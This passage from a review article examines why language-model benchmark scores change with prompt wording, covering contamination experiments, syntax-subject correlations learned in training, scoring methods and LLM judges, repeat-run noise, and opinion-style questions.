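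*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured the effect of exposure more cleanly, using 2,048 newly made programming tasks. Each task came with a code and four possible values, and only a secret list determined which value was right, so a model that had not seen the answer had to guess. Singh trained two versions of each model, each on the answers to a different half of the tasks, and compared them on every task. The table shows how many points exposure added.

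| Model and type of task | Exact task | Paraphrased | Restructured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, database queries | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 7.2 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B, database queries | 10.7 | 10.3 | 5.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 4.3 | 4.1 | 4.5 |

The average gain was 6.3 points on both the exact and the paraphrased tasks, and 4.1 on the restructured ones. Paraphrasing barely reduced the gain for either model. But the code stayed in the prompt when the rest of the task changed, so the models still had the cue they had learned to associate with the answer. MMLU questions have no such code. The experiment shows that models can still use what they memorised when the words around a cue change, but it is weaker evidence about what happens when the words themselves are the cue. The two models also had different settings, so the results don't allow a firm comparison by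 size.

### Models trained on a known number of copies

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, provide the best evidence that models' memory of a benchmark can depend on its exact wording. They trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters from scratch, with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set (5,000 competition problems) in the training data. Scores stayed near zero with ten copies or fewer, then jumped to near the maximum at about 100. When they reworded the problems but kept the numbers, no model solved more than two problems (0.04%), even after training on 316 copies.

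Rewording removed the benefit here but not in Yang and colleagues' experiment, possibly because the models differed in ability. Yang and colleagues' model, Llama-2, could already recognise that two sentences mean the same thing. Schaeffer and colleagues' models were at least 20 times smaller and could solve almost no problems without copying. They also had to reproduce a worked solution, while an MMLU answer is a single letter. The models people use are much more like Llama-2, and Schaeffer and colleagues warn against extrapolating directly to larger models.

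Larger models gained more from the same number of copies, as the memory explanation requires. But that advantage depends on the rest of the training. When Schaeffer and colleagues continued training on fresh text, the benefit of contamination faded more readily in larger models. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) found that in Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models, the effect of leaked mathematics questions grew with size after initial training and after further training on example answers. After reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers, the effect shrank with size and became negative. Most recent models have gone through some reinforcement learning, so the largest of them may not benefit most from leaked questions.

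How well a model remembers a benchmark also depends on how many copies its training data contains and when they appear. For *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted text, including questions from MMLU and other benchmarks, into the training data of 1B and 8B models. The models remembered a text less well when it made up a smaller share of the training data, and could forget it if it appeared only early on. In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), the effect of benchmark questions inserted early in training largely faded, though it was still significant for questions repeated 144 times. A benchmark's age is therefore a poor guide to how much of it a model remembers.

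These experiments show that exposure to test questions can raise scores, and that in very small models the gain can depend entirely on the exact wording. For the models that Cohen-Inger et al. and Lunardi et al. tested, memorisation is only an inference from falling scores, because neither group knew which questions were in the training data.

Wei and colleagues chose at random which questions to insert in their models' training data and how often, from zero to 256 times, and they removed other copies. Their models would therefore allow a direct test of how much memorisation adds to the drop in score when questions are reworded. A researcher could reword both the inserted questions and the ones left out, then subtract the drop on the left-out questions from the drop on the inserted ones. If the 8B model lost six points on inserted questions and two on the others, memorisation would account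 for four of the six. Repeating the test with the 1B model would show whether this effect grows with model size.

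## Sentence patterns tied to subjects during training

If most questions about countries in a language model's training data have the same grammatical form, the model may learn to treat that form as a sign that the answer is a country. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, tested this by choosing which sentence patterns went with which subjects in a training set. Models trained on it did far worse when a fact appeared in a sentence pattern assigned to another subject. The drop in performance was about as large at 13B parameters as at 1B.

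### What a part-of-speech pattern is

A part-of-speech pattern is the sequence of grammatical types in a sentence. "Where is Paris located?" has the pattern adverb, verb, proper noun, past participle. The nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" has the same pattern. In Shaib and colleagues' opening example, a model answers "France" to both.

That answer proves little by itself. A person might also take the second question for a garbled version of the first, and the word "Paris" alone suggests France. To show that the pattern matters, researchers need to know which patterns went with which subjects in training. A pattern can mislead a model when it is much more common within one subject than in the data as a whole:

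P(pattern | subject) > P(pattern).

Developers of most commercial models don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't calculate these probabilities. Researchers can instead build a link into the training data themselves. In a simple example, *Measuring spurious correlations with feature strength* trained a model to tell code from prose, using only Spanish code and English prose. When tested on English code and Spanish prose, the model sorted the texts by language.

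### Pairing patterns with facts on purpose

Shaib and colleagues used facts from Wikipedia, such as the country a place is in, a person's occupation or the genre of a creative work. Their training set had 21,606 examples covering 17 kinds of fact, and each kind had its own sentence pattern. If the 17 kinds were equally common, each pattern would appear in every sentence about its kind of fact and in about 6% of the whole set.

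The researchers kept the wording vague so that it would not reveal the subject. "Is located in" would suggest geography, so for countries they wrote only that the place had "a fundamental association with" the country. They wrote two sentences for each pattern, had Claude Sonnet write more, and checked the results by hand.

They then trained OLMo-2 models with 1B, 7B and 13B parameters on this data. These are open models that had already completed their ordinary training. At each size they used a base version and an instruct version, which had also learned to follow instructions. The tests asked the models to complete sentences like these:

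| Test | Sentence to complete | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with … | Pattern, meaning and words |
| Synonyms | Paris is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to … | Pattern and meaning |
| Opposites | Paris is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with … | Pattern |
| Nonsense | Paris operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under … | Pattern |
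| Paraphrase | One would be correct to state that a fundamental association exists between Paris and … | Meaning |

Each sentence also appeared with facts of a different kind. For example, the sentence for genres might contain "Paris", and the model still had to answer "France".

### A drop of 51 points, with no trend by size

In the next table, "own sentence" means the one that went with that kind of fact in training.

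| OLMo-2 model | Own sentence | Another kind's sentence | Drop in points | Opposites, own pattern | Nonsense, own pattern | Paraphrase of own sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B base | 91% | 35% | 56 | 91% | 14% | 47% |
| 7B base | 92% | 47% | 45 | 91% | 28% | 60% |
| 13B base | 94% | 37% | 57 | 92% | 7% | 81% |
| 1B instruct | 93% | 42% | 51 | 90% | 24% | 53% |
| 7B instruct | 92% | 51% | 41 | 90% | 22% | 75% |
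| 13B instruct | 94% | 40% | 54 | 93% | 13% | 84% |

Shaib and colleagues report a mean performance loss of 0.51 ± 0.06 but don't define the figure. It is probably the average drop in accuracy rather than an accuracy, because the drops in the fourth column average 0.51 and have a standard deviation of about 0.06. Average accuracy was about 93% when the prompt used the sentence pattern for that kind of fact and 42% when it used the pattern for another kind.

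Most experiments on wording can't trace the losses they find to the model's training. When Kostić and colleagues reword a question and scores fall, they show that the wording caused the fall, but not what in training made the model sensitive to it. They can only look for correlations with features such as model size. In this experiment, the researchers decided before training which sentences would go with which kinds of fact. Both sides of the comparison use the same sentences and the same facts, so a sentence that is simply hard to complete should lower both averages. The main remaining difference is whether the sentence and the kind of fact were paired in training.

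The drop does not steadily grow or shrink with model size. In both versions it is smallest at 7B and slightly larger at 13B than at 1B. Shaib and colleagues conclude that neither size nor instruction training reduces the models' reliance on syntax. They tested only three sizes, apparently with one training run for each version, so the smaller drop at 7B may be due to chance.

Larger models were, however, much less sensitive to paraphrasing. Rewording a fact's own sentence lowered the instruct models' scores by 40 points at 1B, 17 at 7B and 10 at 13B, and the base models' scores by 44, 32 and 13 points. This test most resembles the rewordings in other experiments. The larger models were better at recognising a familiar request in a new form, but no better at ignoring a sentence that their training had tied to another kind of answer.

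### Grammar or a familiar kind of sentence?

The nonsense sentences are the most direct test of grammar, because they keep little except the pattern. If the models had tied the pattern itself to a kind of fact, nonsense in the fact's own pattern should have scored higher than nonsense in another pattern. It did not score higher in any of the six models. Scores ranged from 7% to 28% with the fact's own pattern and from 9% to 28% with another.

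By Shaib and colleagues' own criteria, a model that relies on grammar should score high on both the opposites and the nonsense. The models scored high only on the opposites, which don't test grammar alone because they keep the same formal tone and small words such as "to" and "a". In the example about Paris, to "lack" a "detachment" is close to having an association, so the meaning hardly changed. The models may have recognised these sentences because they resembled the ones in training. On the other hand, nonsense may confuse a model so badly that a real effect of grammar is hidden.

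A better test would use a sensible sentence with the same pattern and an unrelated meaning, such as "Paris is often said to need a new mayor by …". A model that answered "France" would be following the sentence's grammar rather than its meaning. *Beyond Memorization* (Scivetti, Torgbi and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to this test by using phrases with identical syntax but different meanings. Performance fell by over 40% on that task, even for OpenAI's o1, which reasons before it answers. However, the researchers did not control the training data, and the task may have been harder for other reasons.

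It is also unclear how many of the answers counted as wrong were mistakes. The vague sentences don't specify which fact is wanted, so their form was one of the few clues the models had. In one case, the prompt put Catalonia in a sentence pattern that had gone with facts about what type of thing something is during training. The model answered "province", which was sensible given that training, but only "Spain" counted as right. Part of the 51-point drop therefore comes from models using the sentence pattern to work out which fact was wanted, rather than ignoring a clear meaning.

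### Models whose training the researchers did not control

Shaib and colleagues then looked for the same link in finished models. They used tasks from Flan V2, a collection of training examples that puts each task into fixed templates. The tasks included judging the sentiment of tweets and deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

The researchers couldn't look up which templates a model had linked to a task, so they inferred it from the model's answers. For example, if a model answered an item correctly with three templates and wrongly with two, they counted the three as matching and the two as non-matching. They left out items that a model answered correctly with every template. Then they replaced words in all the templates with synonyms and compared the matching and non-matching groups.

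| Model | Tweets, matching | Tweets, non-matching | Sentence pairs, matching | Sentence pairs, non-matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 85% | 48% | 61% | 46% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 33% | 33% | 84% | 81% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 44% | 53% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 36% | 44% | 21% |

This procedure would produce a drop in almost any model that is sensitive to wording. Replacing words with synonyms usually doesn't change whether a template works, whatever the reason it worked or failed. A template that is just unclear would therefore give the same result as a learned link between grammar and task.

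The samples also seem to have been very small. On tweets, Llama-4-Maverick's four published scores for matching templates are all multiples of one sixth, and its four for non-matching templates are all multiples of one ninth, as they would be with six and nine cases. With six cases, one answer changes the score by 17 points.

Shaib and colleagues list Llama-4-Maverick in their abstract among the models that show the link, but in their results section they attribute its stable scores on sentence pairs to memorisation. They call the GPT-4o and Llama-4 results speculative because they can't confirm that either model trained on Flan V2. Only OLMo-2-7B is known to have trained on both tasks, and grouping templates by their success weakens the inference for that model too. Zewe reports in MIT News that even the most powerful models can make the mistake, which goes further than this evidence allows.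 Shaib and colleagues also report that such learned links can affect whether models refuse harmful requests.

Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *Syntactic Blind Spots*, also infer a cause from models that had already been trained. They tested five models with 7B or 8B parameters. A language model rewrote the mathematics problems each model got wrong, using the sentence structure of problems that the same model had solved. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 48.3% to 59.7% for Mistral 7B and from 84.5% to 88.9% for Qwen 7B. But they reworded only the failures, so accuracy could not fall. Thakur and colleagues did not try to match familiar structures, yet about three quarters of the wrong answers in their experiment became right under at least one rewording. Williamson and colleagues would need to rewrite the same problems in unrelated structures to show that familiarity made the difference.

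### Links that developers created by accident

No direct replication of the OLMo-2 experiment seems to have appeared by late 2026. The closest independent evidence comes from *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026), which studied links in the real training data of Tülu 3. The research institute Ai2 built Tülu 3 from Llama 3.1 and published the data it used.

Some of that data taught Tülu 3 to reject false assumptions. About 250 examples followed the form "When did James Watt invent the airplane?", with a reply that he didn't. The finished model also denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, which he did. Murray and colleagues retrained models with different numbers of these examples. Removing examples, or adding questions about real inventions with correct answers, made false denials less common. The models still rejected more than 90% of the false claims.

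This is stronger evidence of cause in one respect, because it compares models trained with and without the link. Shaib and colleagues report no comparable model trained on the same facts with the patterns mixed across subjects. But the invention questions share both words and grammar, so we can't tell from them which one the model had learned to react to.

Another test by Murray and colleagues shows how such a link can lower a benchmark score. Tülu 3's training data includes exercises in extracting information from a text, which use phrases such as "You will be shown" and often call for a one-word answer. When the researchers put 1,500 logic questions in this style, Tülu 3's replies became 70% shorter and its accuracy fell by 14%. Qwen2-7B, which was trained on different data, barely changed. Tülu 3 often stopped writing out its reasoning, so the new style could lower its score even if it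 still interpreted the questions correctly.

The 8B, 70B and 405B versions of Tülu 3 all learned these links, with no obvious pattern by size. In *Train Once, Answer All*, text planted in the training data generally affected larger models more, up to 2.7B parameters. Those comparisons involved material such as benchmark questions and invented facts, so they are only indirect evidence about sentence patterns.

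### Why an ordinary passive costs so little

The 51-point drop is much larger than the average drop of 1.64 points that Kostić and colleagues found on MMLU when they changed sentence structure. The two experiments broke links of very different strength between sentence pattern and subject. In the OLMo-2 training data, each kind of fact appeared in only one pattern, whereas in ordinary text every subject appears in both active and passive sentences. Suppose 15% of sentences about chemistry are passive, compared with 10% of all sentences. A passive sentence is then only weak evidence that the subject is chemistry, so a model loses little accuracy when a question changes from one form to the other.

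The 51-point drop also came from sentence patterns that belonged to another kind of fact and so pointed to a different answer, whereas putting a chemistry question in the passive doesn't make it resemble a law question. MMLU questions also make clear what information is wanted, unlike the vague training sentences. Even for the OLMo-2 models, scores fell only 10 to 13 points at 13B when a paraphrase didn't point to another kind of fact.

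The average loss in accuracy can be small even if a few questions depend on a strong link between sentence pattern and subject. If one MMLU question in 30 depended on such a link, and accuracy on those questions fell by 51 points, the average would fall by only 1.7 points. Nobody has shown that the losses on MMLU are concentrated this way. An average loss of a point or two could also mean that every question became slightly harder.

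## How the scoring method affects measured sensitivity

A drop of a point or two after a rewording can also come from how researchers score the answers. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that scoring explains much of the sensitivity reported in earlier work, including much larger changes in accuracy. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with twelve prompt templates for each benchmark. When another language model scored the answers, most of the variation between templates disappeared.

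### Three ways to mark one answer

With string matching, a script searches the reply for a fixed pattern, such as a single letter, and compares the match with the correct answer. With option probabilities, the script takes the option letter with the highest next-token probability as the model's answer. With an LLM judge, a language model receives the question, the correct answer and the reply, and marks the reply right or wrong.

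For example, a question might ask which animal does not lay eggs, where the answer is B, dogs. The first prompt might end with "Give an answer as one letter" and the reworded prompt with "Which one is it?"

| Scoring method | First reply: "B" | Second reply: "A dog does not lay eggs." |
|---|---|---|
| String matching | Right | Wrong, because the reply is not a single letter |
| Option probabilities | Right | Wrong, because the first token is "A", the letter for chickens |
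| LLM judge | Right | Right |

The model can answer correctly in both cases, but two of the three methods record a changed answer. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) illustrates the same confusion with the reply "A possible answer could be C", which starts with "A" but gives C as the answer.

Scoring by option probabilities also produces an answer when the model is about to write something else. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, showed Qwen3-4B a multiple-choice question and asked it to forecast how many readers out of 100 would get it right, choosing from five numbers. The model started to answer the question itself. In one case the letter A had a probability of almost 1, and the five numbers together had about five in a trillion. The scoring method ignored the A and calculated a forecast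 from the relative sizes of the five numbers' probabilities. Across three Qwen3 models, such forecasts predicted readers' success no better than chance. They improved when the researchers began the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about".

### Spread and rankings under a judge

For three multiple-choice benchmarks, Hua and colleagues compared option probabilities with the verdicts of a judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash. On ARC-Challenge, option probabilities put the accuracy of Gemma-2-9B anywhere from 25% to 90%, depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Under the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points under the judge. Twelve scores that far apart would have a standard deviation of at least 3.5, so the range was probably 1.7.)

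The lowest score, 25%, is what guessing would give. One of the twelve templates asks for a reply that begins "I have chosen option", so the first token should be "I". If the script compared the probabilities of the option letters at the first token, those probabilities were very weak evidence of the model's choice.

Older models gave the same result. Llama-2-7B averaged 37% accuracy with a standard deviation of 14 points under automatic scoring, compared with 56% and 1.8 points under the judge. Automatic scoring had apparently missed about a third of the model's correct answers.

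The next table shows how well the models' rankings agreed from one template to another, as an average rank correlation.

| Benchmark | Models | Automatic scoring | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Four open | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA (school science) | Four open | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | Four open | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | One open, three commercial | 0.59 | 0.87 |
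| MATH | All seven | 0.96 | 0.96 |

A ranking of four models is coarse, and the order of the four open models on GPQA Diamond still changed a good deal across templates when the judge scored the answers. Adding the three commercial models raises the correlation on that benchmark to 0.90. This is a less demanding test if the commercial models are clearly stronger, because they will rank above the open models under almost any template.

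On NarrativeQA, automatic scoring counts the words that a reply shares with the reference answer, so "fifty years" gets only half credit when the reference is "50 years". On MATH, the script simplifies mathematical expressions before comparing them, and its results were as stable as the judge's. The problem is therefore crude matching, which a well-designed script can avoid.

Hua and colleagues do not compare model sizes. Their four open models all have between 7 and 9 billion parameters, and the developers of the other three models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash) have not published the models' sizes.

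### Steady averages, changing answers

To check the judge, Hua and colleagues had three students mark the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all twelve templates. The students agreed closely with the judge except on NarrativeQA, where agreement was weaker. Their marks also show how often a model got a question right under some templates and wrong under others:

| Benchmark | Model | Questions with mixed results |
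|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma-2-9B | 14% |
| OpenbookQA | Gemma-2-9B | 20% |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemma-2-9B | 48% |
| NarrativeQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 34% |
| MATH | GPT-4.1-mini | 32% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | GPT-4.1-mini | 12% |

Overall, 27% of the questions had mixed results. That is a lot for a user who cares about the answer to one question rather than the average, although Hua and colleagues present the other 73% as evidence that templates have minimal impact on correctness. On ARC-Challenge, one question in seven had mixed results even though Gemma's average accuracy barely moved. Some of these changes have causes other than wording. The MATH templates also used different worked examples, and the students marked ambiguous replies as wrong.

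This makes the study easier to reconcile with BenchDrift, which used an LLM judge and still found that about two thirds of problems flipped at least once. Hua and colleagues changed only the text around the questions and mainly report the spread of average scores, while Thakur and colleagues, in BenchDrift, reworded the problems and counted individual flips. A judge can remove errors caused by the format of a reply, but the model's answers can still change.

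### Judges are sensitive to wording too

Replacing a script with a language model brings in another model that may be sensitive to wording. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, present their work partly as a reply to Hua and colleagues, who compared ways of scoring a model but did not measure how stable the scorer was. They gave 25 judges 880 items, each with two differently worded instructions. For example, one instruction asked whether a statement was "factually correct" and the other whether it was "accurate". They also repeated identical prompts, so that they could calculate

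cost of rewording = agreement between two wordings − agreement between two identical prompts.

A negative result means that rewording changed more verdicts than repetition did. On average, rewording lowered agreement by 5.7 points for judging facts, 4.5 for choosing the better of two responses and 3.4 for choosing the more relevant of two passages. Agreement fell by 18.1 points for rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, but by only 7.4 when the researchers reduced the five ratings to "high" and "low", since a judge's ratings can differ in more ways on a scale with more steps.

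The earlier version of the benchmark had serious flaws, including an instruction that reversed the meaning of yes and no, which made every judge look more sensitive than it was. The rebuilt version still has no independent check that each pair of instructions asks for the same judgement.

The judge in Hua and colleagues' experiment compared replies with a known correct answer, which is easier than judging whether a statement is true. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) tested a task closer to that comparison. Five models rated answers from 1 to 5 against a reference answer, using five wordings of the instructions. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, agreement across wordings averaged 0.47, ranging from 0.20 for Qwen3-VL to 0.85 for GPT-OSS-120B. In a smaller test, repeating identical prompts gave about 0.89. A simple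 choice between "match" and "no match" would probably be more stable than a five-point rating.

These results don't show that judges created the flips in BenchDrift. If a study uses the same judging instructions throughout, a judge's sensitivity to those instructions can shift all the results, but it can't by itself favour one wording of a problem over another. A more serious risk is that the judge's verdict depends on the style of the reply, which may change when the problem is reworded. Thakur and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. If their judge accepted borderline answers more readily for the original problems than for the reworded ones, strong models would appear to lose more than they did.

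The choice of judge can also affect the results. In BenchDrift, replacing the models that checked and marked the rewordings changed the average share of problems lost much more than replacing the model that wrote them, which changed it by less than two points. In Hua and colleagues' experiment, the standard deviation for Gemini 2.0 Flash on ARC-Challenge was 0.5 points when GPT-4o-mini marked its replies and 2.0 when Gemini marked its own.

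### The same prompt twice

Some answers flip without any change in wording. Atil and colleagues found this with GPT-4o even at a temperature of 0, where a model should always pick the most probable next token.

*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (October 2026) reports the results of running four models twice, with identical settings, on 6,596 wordings of 902 GSM8K problems. From the first run to the second, 1.2% to 2.3% of the outcomes changed, about equally in both directions. For Qwen3 8B the rate was 2.2% in its ordinary mode and 1.7% when it reasoned at length first, so longer reasoning did not make its results less stable in this test.

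This gives a rough limit on how much repetition noise could contribute to BenchDrift. If two runs disagree on 2% of outcomes, a single run departs from the model's usual result about 1% of the time. Over 20 rewordings, the share of problems with at least one such accident would be

1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 18%.

The share would be lower if the accidents repeatedly affected the same unstable problems. BenchDrift's models lost a right answer on an average of 46% of problems, so noise at this rate could explain some of the losses but not most. Other models or software might be noisier.

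Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) also found in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* that rewording a prompt changes results much more than rerunning it. Repeated runs at temperature 0 changed the outcome of 0.7% to 2.7% of items on three commercial services. Prompt changes meant to preserve the meaning produced typical variation 11 to 58 times as large.

Current commercial models do not always give the same answer to a repeated prompt either. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) tested 14 commercial services, including one running Claude Opus 5.5, by sending each service 70 prompts ten times each over two days. Twelve services changed at least one assessment. One change in a service's 700 responses was enough to count, and some prompts were hundreds of thousands of characters long, so the result is weak evidence of how often a short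 question would get a different answer.

### Effects on comparisons of model size

Correcting for this noise can reverse a comparison between model sizes. The table shows three Qwen3 judges that rated the coherence of summaries in Bellibatlu and colleagues' experiment.

| Judge | Agreement, identical prompts | Agreement, two wordings | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 72.8% | 56.0% | −16.8 points |
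| Qwen3 14B | 78.0% | 57.6% | −20.4 points |
| Qwen3 32B | 97.6% | 70.4% | −27.2 points |

The largest model's answers agree most often across wordings, but that agreement is also furthest below its agreement on identical prompts. The smaller models' answers to identical prompts already varied so often that their agreement had less room to fall. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore don't interpret differences when agreement on identical prompts is below 90%, which excludes the two smaller models here. On judging facts, where all three models meet that threshold, the differences were −6.0, −4.2 and −4.4 points. They conclude that size did not predict stability within this family.

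String matching can distort such comparisons in a different way. Suppose a model knows a share *A* of the answers and breaks the required format in a share *b* of its replies, whether or not the answer is right. Its measured accuracy is then

*A* × (1 − *b*).

String matching rejects a share *b* of correct answers because of their format. If *b* is the same under every wording, scores are too low, but string matching creates no false sensitivity. If a rewording raises *b* from 5% to 25%, a model with a true accuracy *A* of 90% appears to lose 18 points, while one with *A* = 40% appears to lose 8. The stronger model therefore looks more sensitive even though the rewording disrupts both models' formatting equally. In this example, string matching would exaggerate the weaker model's loss more only if the rewording raised its *b* by more than 2.25 times as many points as the stronger model's.

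Results are mixed on whether small models break the format more often. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) scored 36 models with 135 million to 70 billion parameters by string matching and compared the scores with an LLM judge's. The table shows how many points lower the string-matching scores were.

| Model | Multiple choice | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 1B | 0.9 | 11.9 |
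| Llama-3 3B | 13.1 | 7.0 |
| Llama-3 8B | 23.3 | 5.4 |
| Llama-3 70B | 1.1 | 30.4 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 20.8 | 10.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 3.2 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7.0 | 15.2 |
| Qwen3 14B | 19.3 | 15.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 23.8 | 10.3 |

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues report that larger models usually make fewer formatting errors, but Llama-3 70B broke the format in over 60% of its mathematics replies. The number of points lost in scoring doesn't rise or fall steadily with model size, partly because a script can find an answer and still fail to match it with the correct one. This seems to have been Qwen3 32B's main problem on multiple choice. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) also found more format failures in smaller models, which sometimes wrote a whole sum where the script expected only the result. Neither experiment tested whether rewording the prompt changes these failure rates more in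 small models than in large ones.

Scoring a model by the probabilities it gives each answer option can also hide sensitivity. In Lunardi and colleagues' experiment, six small models nearly always chose the same option number. If these models were about to write something other than an option number, the method recorded a very stable but meaningless preference.

Format failures can't be the only reason that larger models sometimes look more robust. Qin and colleagues measured how an edit changes the combined influence of the prompt's words on the model's output, without marking answers, and sensitivity was still lower in larger models.

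Style words could create the opposite bias. If a larger model follows an instruction to be "sarcastic" more fully, its replies may be harder for a script to read, and string matching would then exaggerate its sensitivity. None of these experiments tests that directly, but the closest evidence comes from *CAVEWOMAN* (2026), which studied compressed language in prompts and replies. On science and mathematics questions from MMLU, the script could extract an answer from 49% of the replies of Gemma-4-E4B, a small model, before compression and from 88% after it. Compression raised the rate for GPT-4o by 17 percentage points. Because unreadable replies counted as wrong, compression could seem to improve a model's knowledge when it had only made the replies easier for the script to read.

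A direct test would collect replies from several sizes of one model family, with and without "sarcastic" in the prompt, and score the same replies by string matching and by a judge that people had checked. If the drop in score shrank more for larger models than for smaller ones under the judge, string matching had exaggerated the larger models' sensitivity.

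## Questions without a correct answer

Some questions, such as which film to watch or whether to leave a meeting to help a friend, have no correct answer. Researchers who study them measure how often a model's choice changes when the wording does, or how far the whole distribution of answers moves, rather than counting correct answers gained and lost.

The share of choices that change after a rewording is a simple measure, but it means little without a baseline for how often choices change when the same prompt is repeated. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports the results of asking GPT-4o 1,000 times whether to pull the lever in the trolley problem, a standard dilemma about diverting a runaway trolley. The model answered yes 41.5% of the time and no 30.7%, and otherwise avoided a clear answer or refused. Two replies to the same prompt would therefore fall into different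 categories about two thirds of the time. OpenAI's o1-mini answered yes 99.2% of the time, so two of its replies would differ less than 2% of the time. A rewording that changed 60% of choices would be unremarkable for GPT-4o but a very large effect for o1-mini.

The other approach collects many answers to each wording and compares the two distributions. A common measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

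JSD(*P*, *Q*) = *H*(*M*) − [*H*(*P*) + *H*(*Q*)] / 2,

where *P* and *Q* are the distributions under the two wordings, *M* is their average and *H* is entropy, which is higher when answers are more evenly spread. If a model always answers yes to one wording and always no to the other, *H*(*P*) and *H*(*Q*) are zero, *M* is an even split and the divergence is at its maximum. If the distributions match, it is zero. The measure doesn't show which answer became more common, and versions of it have different maximums, so its values are best compared within one study.

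### Film lists and privacy ratings

*PARSE* (Lacalamita, 2026), a master's thesis at York University in Toronto, tested how grammar, typing errors and dialect affect two kinds of answer. The first was a list of ten recommended films. Lacalamita wrote 200 requests and made 127 grammatical variants of each, using every combination of seven features of informal or dialect English, such as dropping "am" or replacing "don't want any" with "ain't want no". Six more variants each contained one kind of typing error. GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.2 3B and DeepSeek LLM 7B answered every request and variant, and Lacalamita compared the films' average IMDb rating for each variant with the average for the original request.

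Lacalamita also sent each original request ten times. The repeated lists typically shared nine or ten of their ten titles, and the average rating typically varied by 0.02 to 0.04 points. Grammatical changes changed the average rating by no more than 0.03 points in any model. Stray or missing spaces raised it by 0.63 points in Llama and 0.33 in DeepSeek, and shuffling the letters inside longer words raised it by 0.36 in Llama and 0.23 in DeepSeek.

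Recommendations with a higher average rating aren't necessarily better. One request asked for a "raw" film and ruled out "over-marketed fluff", yet typing errors pushed the lists towards popular, generic titles. Perhaps the errors reduced the influence of the unusual preferences, so the models recommended famous films instead. Grammatical changes had only a small effect on the average rating, but that average can stay the same even if every title changes. The grammatical changes did lead Llama to recommend more popular films, with an increase two to three times the run-to-run variation.

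In a second test, Lacalamita asked the models to rate, on a five-point scale, how acceptable it was to share particular information about someone in an educational setting. This time the variants included African American Vernacular English, Indian English and "Gen Z" English. Grammatical changes again had little effect, while typing errors and dialect made the ratings more restrictive. If that holds for real users, people could get different advice about the same situation because of how they write. But GPT-4o-mini wrote the dialect versions, and Lacalamita warns that they may be closer to caricature than authentic speech.

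The film results weakly suggest that larger models are less affected by stray spaces. The spaces shifted the popularity of the recommended films by about 30 times the run-to-run variation in the 3B Llama model, six times in the 7B DeepSeek model and 2.5 times in GPT-4o-mini. However, the models come from three developers, and GPT-4o-mini's size is unknown.

### The same instructions for people and models

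Survey researchers have long known that people's answers also depend on how a question is asked. In *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) gave people and models the same reworded instructions. Five open models labelled texts for offensiveness, politeness, irony and emotion, tasks on which people often disagree. Each model gave 100 answers per text and wording. For offensiveness and emotion, people in the United States also labelled texts, using the original instructions and nine variants. Ten people labelled each text under each wording, and nobody saw more than one wording of a task.

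The table shows the average distance between the five models' answers to the original and reworded instructions, calculated from the published scores. It also shows whether people's answers changed significantly.

| Change to the instructions | Offensiveness: models | Offensiveness: people | Emotion: models | Emotion: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different set of labels | 0.47 | Changed | 0.42 | Changed |
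| Request for a confidence score | 0.35 | Changed | 0.16 | No clear change |
| Labels in another order | 0.27 | Changed | 0.21 | No clear change |
| Labels in capitals | 0.25 | No clear change | 0.15 | No clear change |
| Typing errors in the labels | 0.23 | No clear change | 0.25 | Changed |
| Request to be careful | 0.09 | No clear change | 0.07 | Changed |
| Conjunction changed, such as an added "or" | 0.06 | No clear change | 0.03 | No clear change |

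Changing the set of labels affected both people and models in both tasks. Adding definitions of the task and its labels also changed people's offensiveness ratings. Li, Papay and Klinger conclude that typing errors and reordered labels affect people less than they affect models, though each had a significant effect on people in one of the two tasks.

The distances themselves are a poor way to compare people with models, because with only ten answers per text, two groups of people will differ by about 0.3 whatever their instructions are. Even the changed conjunction, which had no significant effect on people, gave distances of 0.31 and 0.32. People's higher average distance (0.32, compared with 0.22 for models) therefore doesn't show that they are more sensitive to wording. The models' distances varied far more from one change to another (a standard deviation of 0.14, compared with 0.03 for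 people), which fits the conclusion that wording matters more to models.

The significance tests may also exaggerate people's sensitivity. They treat all the answers as independent, although each person labelled 20 texts. A few people who found almost everything offensive could shift the results for many texts at once, which could look like an effect of the instructions.

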